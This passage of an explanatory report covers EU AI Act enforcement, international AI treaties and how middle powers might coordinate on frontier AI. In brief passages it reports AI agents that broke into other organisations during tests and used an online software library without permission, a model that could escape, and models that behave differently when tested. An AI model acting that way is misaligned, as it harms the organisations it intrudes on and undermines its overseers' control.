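| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | No major developer |
| Signed only Safety and Security | xAI | None |
| Did not sign | Meta | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |

Meta said in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules. The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

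Chinese laboratories also stayed out of a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign. According to a Chinese legal commentary published by Huxiu (2026), staying out will make compliance in Europe more expensive for them and leave them with no say in how the rules develop. But if they sign and expand there, they may run into Beijing's own limits on sending frontier models abroad.

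### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reported the requests on 26 August.

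Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. A second set of requests, about copyright and missing summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the law, but a company that ignores one gets a second request and then risks a fine.

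In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins at other organisations. It had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

The duty to report incidents has a mixed record so far. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which no American federal law required it to report to Washington. But it filed no report in May, when its agents used RubyGems, an online software library, without permission. Independent researchers revealed that episode and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and fetched public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* ("OpenAI did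 not report a security incident") points out that the Act leaves unclear how severe a "serious incident" has to be. The US-China incident channel leaves the same question open, but in Europe a regulator and eventually a court can settle it.

The AI Office may not have the capacity to use all its powers. It employs about 125 people, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The office can draw on a new panel of 60 independent scientists, and the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself.

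### Comply, delay or withdraw

Suppose an American laboratory has an annual turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from Europe, and has just finished a model above the threshold. In this hypothetical case, proper testing would take six weeks and would show that the model helps users break into hospital networks if they call the attack a training exercise.

The largest possible fine is €600 million, while leaving Europe would cost this company €4 billion a year in sales. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is therefore a bigger threat to the company than the fine. But the Commission is constrained in using that power, because doing so would also deprive European businesses of services they pay €4 billion a year for.

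| What the laboratory does | Safety in Europe | Safety elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, and repairs the model for everyone | Better | Better |
| Tests, and adds a filter for European accounts only | Slightly better | Unchanged |
| Launches elsewhere now and in Europe six weeks later, after the tests | Exposed for six weeks | Better once the repair reaches everyone |
| Launches everywhere except Europe, untested | Exposed indefinitely | Unchanged |

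A criminal in another country can use the unrepaired model to attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not the model is on sale in France. The European filter stops only attackers who have European accounts and can't disguise their location. Delaying the European release has the same weakness, and it also prevents European hospitals from using the model to find their own weak points. If the laboratory withdraws for good, the AI Office also loses most of its power over the laboratory.

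So the Act protects Europeans from this kind of harm mainly when a company chooses the first option, which also protects everyone else. Companies will often choose it because maintaining a second version of a frontier model is inconvenient. But companies have held products back before. In 2024 Meta withheld the licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models from companies based in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though its dispute then was mostly over privacy law.

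The American government can also decide for a company whether to offer a model in Europe. Anthropic's Mythos model was subject to American restrictions, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test the model only after months of talks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* ("Can Europe really protect its citizens from AI going wrong?"). An EU official told AFP that this could happen again. If Washington bars a model from export, the model is not on the European market for the Commission to restrict, but Europeans can still be harmed by how others use it.

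### A Chinese model that anyone can download

According to the Commission's guidelines, publishing a model's weights online where Europeans can download them counts as placing the model on the European market. Open models are exempt from some paperwork unless they have systemic risk. On paper, Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore have the same duties for a powerful open model as Google does.

Many Chinese models may escape the strict duties because their developers have learned to train with little computation. DeepSeek's R1 used less than half the EU's threshold for training computation, so those duties would apply to such a model only if the Commission designated it individually.

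Enforcement is harder still. A 3 percent fine means little to a company that gives its model away and earns almost nothing in Europe, and the €15 million alternative is hard to collect from a company with no European assets. A recall can't remove copies already on thousands of computers. If the developer declares that its model is not for Europe, the duties pass to whoever builds the model into a product sold there. That could be a small German software company that has never seen the training data and doesn't know how to test for biological risks.

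European demand for Chinese models is growing. Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into industrial software, and Huxiu cites a company that cut its costs about 95 percent by switching from Claude to DeepSeek. The American order on Fable 5 has also made Chinese models more attractive.

Europe can examine an open model's weights without the developer's help. The EU's Joint Research Centre and ENISA are testing Chinese open models on their own computers, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing Politico. The research centre has not asked Chinese developers for special access. European companies could use its results to decide which models to avoid, though only after publication.

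### A model that never goes on sale

The summer's break-ins happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption does not include deliberate testing in real-world conditions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, conclude that Europeans are unprotected from such experiments.

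The Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman added that the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation whose central ideas concern placing something on a market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*) argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack but that a similar incident might not be reportable in future.

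Much probably depends on the developer's plans. If it already sells the model in Europe, it can hardly claim that its duties stop whenever it runs another test. If it intends to sell the model later, it will have to account for its testing and security when it does, which gives it a reason to behave well beforehand. The Commission's case is weakest for a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. Such a model could be the most capable in the world, and it could escape. Prosecutors could still use ordinary laws against hacking, but only after the damage was done. Those laws also usually require intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the model to break in.

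Benifei and his colleagues want clearer rules. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators state what they could demand after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Either change would help, as long as the developer has something to lose in Europe.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law binds governments, not companies. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. By joining, states promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democratic institutions, to assess and limit risks, and to give people harmed by AI a way to complain. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

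The treaty has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research on systems not yet in use is also mostly exempt. For private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures", a choice the United States had pushed for. A conference of the parties reviews progress but can't impose fines.

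The Council of Europe's AI treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, as did Britain, Israel and the EU. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including three Council members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it. American ratification looks very unlikely under Trump, who objects to "globalist regulation", and without it the signature imposes few obligations on the United States. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join later only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it.

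The convention adds little to the AI Act's protections against risks from frontier models. It sets no compute threshold and no test for dangerous abilities, and it exempts the military uses that most worry the US and Chinese governments.

### Are the rules spreading or shrinking?

Like the European law, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets duties by risk and requires large foreign providers to name a local representative. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, much as the Code does. It is difficult to tell how much these measures imitate Europe's. South Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years, and the EU's own compute threshold followed the example of Biden's October 2023 executive order. China wrote its rules for generative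 AI before the EU finished the Act.

Companies' actions are better evidence of influence. Six large American developers signed a code written in Europe, and OpenAI reported an accident in its test environment to officials in Brussels. Neither action proves that any model is safer, but both happened while the American government opposed regulation.

The EU has also delayed or dropped some of its AI rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the delay became law in 2026. Most of these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The official reason was that technical standards were not ready. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40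 European companies had also asked for a two-year pause. The Commission had already dropped a plan for AI liability rules in February 2025, the same week Vance attacked European regulation in Paris.

The delay did not apply to the rules for general-purpose models. One likely reason is that those rules cover a few mostly American laboratories, so European industry has less reason to lobby against them than against the high-risk duties. Those duties apply to thousands of European businesses, which complained to their own governments.

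The US government has retaliated, or threatened to, when the EU has fined American technology companies. After the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 under its rules for online platforms, the State Department barred a former European commissioner from the United States. After Brussels fined Google about $1 billion under a competition law in July 2026, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs. The AI Office has not yet provoked a similar response, because it is not known to have fined a developer or ordered a model off the market.

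The X case also took two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, which is a long time given how fast AI models are improving.

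## A coalition without either power

The EU regulates American and Chinese developers alone, and a larger group of states might have more influence. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland launched a joint appeal with the backing of 18 other countries and the European Commission. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they ask for three things:

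- companies should test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess them;
- governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The other signatories include Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed, although they had helped found WAICO in July. A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain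 and France did not sign, and the call creates no agency, thresholds or duty to test (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

A few governments have followed it up. Norway will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Britain did not sign, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the UN to lead work on a global agreement. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its government is considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents.

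In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* ("Heads of state demand strict control of advanced AI"), Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement will take years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. He would rather governments enforce the laws they already have. He is probably right about the timing, but most of the signatories have no law like Europe's to enforce.

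### Build together, ban together or certify

Researchers have proposed more ambitious ways for middle powers to act together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that they build frontier AI jointly. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* summarises a proposed treaty meant to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that certifies countries with adequate AI rules, backed by limits on trade with uncertified countries.

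| | Joint development | Ban on superintelligence | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | "Bridge powers", roughly the capable states other than the US and China | Any state; the treaty takes effect once members have 20 percent of world GDP and of world population | Any state whose rules pass; a small group could start |
| Obligations | Pool money, computing power and researchers | Stay within agreed limits on AI research and punish violations together | License large models, their developers and data centres |
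| Pressure on outsiders | None directly | Export and import controls, then sanctions, then economic isolation | No imports that rely on uncertified AI, and no chip exports to uncertified countries |

**Joint development.** The Paris Peace Forum's summary of the *Blueprint* lists more than €20 billion of European computing capacity, much of it still planned. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the US and China. That figure overstates how many researchers a coalition could draw on, since it would include a Canadian who works for Google in California.

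The money also looks small compared with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners said in January 2025 they would invest in American data centres over four years. Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came close to the frontier far more cheaply, but warn that time to catch up is running out.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the computing cluster for a frontier training run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself. It suggests that allies share this cost in a partnership led by the United States. That would make the project affordable but leave Washington in charge. Forethought advises middle powers to invest in factories, robots and semiconductors, which powerful AI will need, rather than build frontier models.

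A joint laboratory would protect its members if Washington cut off access again, as it did with Fable 5 in June. Its effect on safety is less clear, because it would add one more competitor to the race.

**A ban.** The case for the treaty starts from the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that can neither win the race nor stop it has to ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty. The treaty would instead set red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. All members would impose the penalties at the same time, so that a superpower could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous research as if it were an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Few governments would make that threat against the US and China, because both have nuclear weapons and many of those governments rely on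 the US for defence.

The 20 countries that signed in September fall short of the treaty's threshold for taking effect, with roughly 15 percent of the world's output and about 6 percent of its people. Adding India and Japan would bring both shares above 20 percent. The paper concedes that timing matters even more than size, because a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory.

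**Certification.** Trager and colleagues copy civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks whether each country supervises its airlines properly. If a country falls short, the American aviation authority can bar all of its airlines from the United States, however careful any one of them is. An international AI organisation would likewise certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would have to license three things:

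- models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ operations, the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether;
- companies that train such models;
- data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 specialised chips, which could not serve unlicensed developers.

National regulators would inspect laboratories, so no foreign official would need to see a laboratory's secrets. Countries too poor to run their own regulator could ask the organisation to do the technical work.

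Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political will, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues would certify a country only if it wrote the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would need political will to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that if an important market left, others might follow.

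They designed this for a world in which the leading AI states take part. If neither power had a certificate, a full import ban would force members to give up almost every leading model, including those inside ordinary office software. Whether they could bear that depends on the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". A hospital in Oslo could manage with a certified open model if the gap were small, but if it were large, the ban would hurt the coalition more than it hurt California's AI companies.

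### What these states hold, and who could hurt them

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable new models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. But neither country can make the most advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

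| | What it holds | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. | ASML makes a vital part in California. In 2025 China blocked chip exports by the Dutch-based company Nexperia. |
| Taiwan | TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. | China claims the island, and the United States arms it. |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make about four fifths of the fast memory in AI chips. | American troops defend it. China punished Korean companies in 2017 over an American missile defence system. |
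| Japan | Its companies lead in several chip-making chemicals and machines. | American troops defend it. China restricted rare earth exports to it in 2010. |
| European Union | About 450 million consumers and over €20 billion of computing capacity, partly planned | American tariffs |
| Canada | Leading research institutes, such as Mila in Montreal | The United States buys most of its exports. |
| Kazakhstan | Minerals, cheap electricity and a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion involving Nvidia | American chips and Chinese investment |

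Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, about three weeks before it signed up to WAICO. The State Department has since warned that nobody can be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a real part in rival projects. The department presumably meant WAICO, but an American official who disliked another coalition's rules could apply the warning to that coalition too.

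Holding back chip equipment would also work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep running. TSMC would lose its biggest customers. China would feel even less pressure, because the Netherlands already withholds ASML's most advanced machines from it. These states therefore have most leverage over the United States, on which many of them depend for defence. MIRI's researchers argue that a partial coalition can stop superintelligence if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. A coalition without either power might control the factories, but it would control very little of the cloud computing. A coalition of the September signatories would not control the factories either, since Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not sign.

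Winter-Levy thinks almost any middle power gains from an indispensable position in the supply chain. But he mainly wants countries to use that position to keep their access to the best models. If the Dutch government uses its influence to get Mythos for Dutch banks, it has less left to demand safety tests.

The columnist Gideon Rachman doubts the idea of a middle-power coalition in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), because he thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that no middle power can match the US or China on its own, but argues that together they can keep some freedom to choose.

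Canada's trade dispute with the United States shows the pressure a middle power can face. According to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*, Washington put a 50 percent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods in August 2026, after trade talks collapsed, and Canada matched the tariffs. Prime Minister Mark Carney said one American demand was to limit Canada's freedom to make new trade alliances. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told GZERO that middle powers do better on narrower issues and when they avoid confronting the great powers directly.

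### Total effort, weakest link, best effort

How much a partial coalition can achieve depends on the task. Economists distinguish shared goods by how the contributions of different countries combine.

| The result depends on | Familiar example | AI task | What a coalition achieves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total effort | Cutting carbon emissions | Limiting dangerous training | A reduction in proportion to its share |
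| The weakest participant | A dike around an island | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Little until almost everyone joins |
| One best effort | Inventing a vaccine | Publishing a test method | Potentially the whole benefit |

**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. If 97 of 100 suppliers do this, a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen can still look for one of the other three, but the search will be longer and riskier. Coalition members could also refuse to buy from suppliers that don't screen, which would give the last three a commercial reason to start.

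If Canada's institute found a reliable way to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, it could publish the method without anyone's permission, and laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou could use it the next day. CAISI has already helped others in this way by writing code that institutes used in the nine-language test. But a published method reduces danger only if developers use it.

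**Limiting dangerous training.** If every large training run carries a small risk of an accident, each run that a coalition prevents or makes safer lowers the total risk. But if one runaway system could overpower everyone, a single country that continues such training can undo the restraint of all the others. The proposed superintelligence treaty is based on this second view, which explains its severe penalties.

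### Nine points out of ten

To use invented numbers, suppose that advanced AI carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. US and Chinese systems account for 9 of those 10 percentage points, and all other countries' systems account for 1.

If all the other countries formed a coalition and made their own systems perfectly safe, the annual risk would fall to 9 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would fall from 65 to 61 percent. If strict rules drove half of the coalition's risky developers to the United States, the annual risk would be 9.5 percent.

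If the coalition did nothing about its own systems but lowered the risk from American and Chinese ones by a fifth, through better tests and conditions on market access, it would remove 1.8 points, almost twice as much as perfect safety at home would. A coalition should therefore judge a measure mainly by whether it changes what happens in American and Chinese laboratories.

The example treats all risks as the same kind, but a member can prevent some harms at home, such as fraud committed with a poorly safeguarded chatbot, whatever the US and China do.

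### Why coalitions stop at three

Countries may also refuse to join even if they would all be better off cooperating. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties. Because there is no world government to enforce a treaty, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. Making q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone stops at one unit. Members of a coalition also count the benefits to one another, so each member makes three units in a coalition of three and ten in a coalition of ten.

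| Members | Effort by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

With two members, another country gets 11.5 whether it joins or not, so it may as well join. With three, a fourth would get 14 by joining but 15.5 by staying out, because it benefits from the members' work without contributing to it. The coalition therefore stops growing at three members and achieves only about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add.

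Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, also modelled countries that interact repeatedly and can punish a cheat, provided that they would not rather forgive it and start afresh. He concluded from both models that treaties can do little when many countries share the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, adds that how many countries are too many depends on the problem, and can range from three to more than 200. *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had four countries, as a success. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that with many countries, two rival agreements do no better than one. Competing AI blocs would therefore not escape the problem.

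The simple model assumes identical countries, but AI capability is concentrated in two states. A deal between Washington and Beijing is therefore the small-number case, in which cooperation is most likely under Barrett's theory. The coalition has many members, which makes cooperation harder, and lacks both of the countries that matter most.

### How trade changes the sum

Trade measures can make staying out less attractive. Suppose, in the same example, that members stop trading with outsiders and that each lost trading partner reduces a country's net benefit by 4. When nine countries are members, the last outsider would get 81.5 without the trade ban because it benefits from the members' high effort. The ban reduces this by 36, to 45.5. It would get 50 as a member, so it joins.

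The ban also hurts the countries that impose it. If only three countries join and cut off the other seven, each member loses 28, far more than it gains from the coalition. A sensible treaty therefore starts its trade ban only once enough countries have joined, and the superintelligence treaty's 20 percent threshold serves that purpose.

The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It banned members from trading these chemicals with non-members, and later from importing non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators. The treaty took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. From 1990 richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every UN member has now ratified the protocol, and the world has phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals.

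The trade ban was only one reason for this success. Industry found affordable substitutes quickly, and the United States expected large health benefits even from acting alone. Trager and colleagues cite a broader 2022 study, which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach trade provisions to treaties they already want to work, so this finding doesn't prove that the provisions made the treaties more effective.

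The Montreal Protocol had the largest producers as members from the start, including the United States. An AI coalition would be trying to put the same pressure on the largest producers without having them as members. Goods made with AI are also harder to check. A customs officer can find the coolant in a refrigerator, but when the protocol's members considered banning goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent, they concluded that it wasn't feasible. An import ban on everything that AI helped to produce would have the same difficulty with nearly every product. Chips and access to a named model would be much easier to control.

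### Two treaties without great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan never joined. The Kyoto Protocol, also from 1997, limited greenhouse gas emissions from richer countries. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China ratified it but faced no emissions limit because it counted as a developing country.

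| | Mine Ban Treaty | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines | All 36 countries that took part fully in the period 2008–2012 met their targets, some with bought credits |
| Non-members, or members without limits | The legal trade in mines almost ended; Russia has used mines heavily in Ukraine | China's emissions more than tripled between 1990 and 2012 |
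| Overall result | Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to 9 in 2013, then rose to about 17 in 2024 | World carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012 |

The mine treaty seems to have influenced some countries that stayed out. The United States has barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and for many years said it hoped to join eventually. But it stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, and it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Public revulsion at the injuries mines cause may have led to both the campaign for the treaty and the American restraint.

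Kyoto's members met their targets partly through luck. Emissions in eastern Europe had fallen sharply when communist-era industry collapsed, and the 2008 financial crisis reduced them elsewhere. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that the commitments lowered members' domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not lower the emissions from producing the goods they consumed, because members imported more from countries without limits. AI development could also move to countries without limits, and faster, since a company can rent computing power abroad within a day.

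The landmine and emissions treaties had different results partly because of who benefits from them. A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers whatever the United States does, while the benefit of cutting emissions is spread across the whole world. Most work to reduce frontier AI risks is like cutting emissions in this respect. Anti-personnel mines were also old weapons of limited value to a modern army, whereas governments expect AI to become more valuable every year.

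Even the mine treaty has begun to lose members. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were among the first to sign the AI call a year later. They might also abandon AI limits that a hostile neighbour ignored.

### The first years

These precedents favour starting with work that helps members even if nobody else joins. The September signatories could begin, ideally with Britain, Japan and South Korea.

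1. In the first year they could pool their testers and examine every major open-weight model in the week it comes out. They would publish their methods and most results, and keep the details of weapons tests to themselves. They could also agree on one form for reporting AI incidents, with one office to receive it.
2. In the second year each member could require DNA suppliers to screen orders. Governments could also agree to buy AI only from developers that report incidents and admit the coalition's evaluators before release. This costs members far less than an import ban, because their private companies could still use any model.
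3. From the third year they could certify one another's regulators, along the lines that Trager and colleagues suggest, and keep a register of the advanced chips on their territory. Export limits on chip equipment would stay in reserve for an emergency, since using them would invite retaliation and could split the group.

The purchasing rule has the best chance of changing American and Chinese behaviour. A developer that wants contracts with twenty governments would have to test before release. As under the EU's AI Act, it would often fix any problems for all its users at once. But it could decide that the contracts are not worth the trouble, particularly if the White House told it to refuse them.

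The coalition could not inspect a laboratory that wanted nothing from it, or stop a training run in California or Hangzhou. It would do little to govern military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence because so many of the rules are unpublished that nobody can tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The coalition also could not guarantee its members access to the best models, and a government that badly wants access will be tempted to make its own arrangement with Washington.

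Either power should be able to join part of the arrangement without accepting all of it. China could start by sending testers to a joint exercise on fraud, and the United States by exchanging incident reports. A few terms set in advance would make later membership easier:

- The conditions are public and identical for both powers, so that neither can accuse the coalition of working for the other.
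- A power's own regulator does the inspecting at home, and the coalition checks only whether that regulator does its job.
- The governing board reserves seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.
- Trade limits end on the day a country receives its certificate.

Under the superintelligence treaty, a large enough coalition is meant to make the United States and China compete to join, because whichever joined first would isolate the other. But if the United States joined first, Beijing would probably see the coalition as another American alliance and stay away, so the board should offer both countries their seats at the same time.

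The United States and China could also make an agreement first and invite others later. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, states with particular leverage over AI could later join the two powers on the council. The Netherlands and South Korea would have a good claim to seats, and a coalition that already had working tests and a chip register could ask for a seat too.
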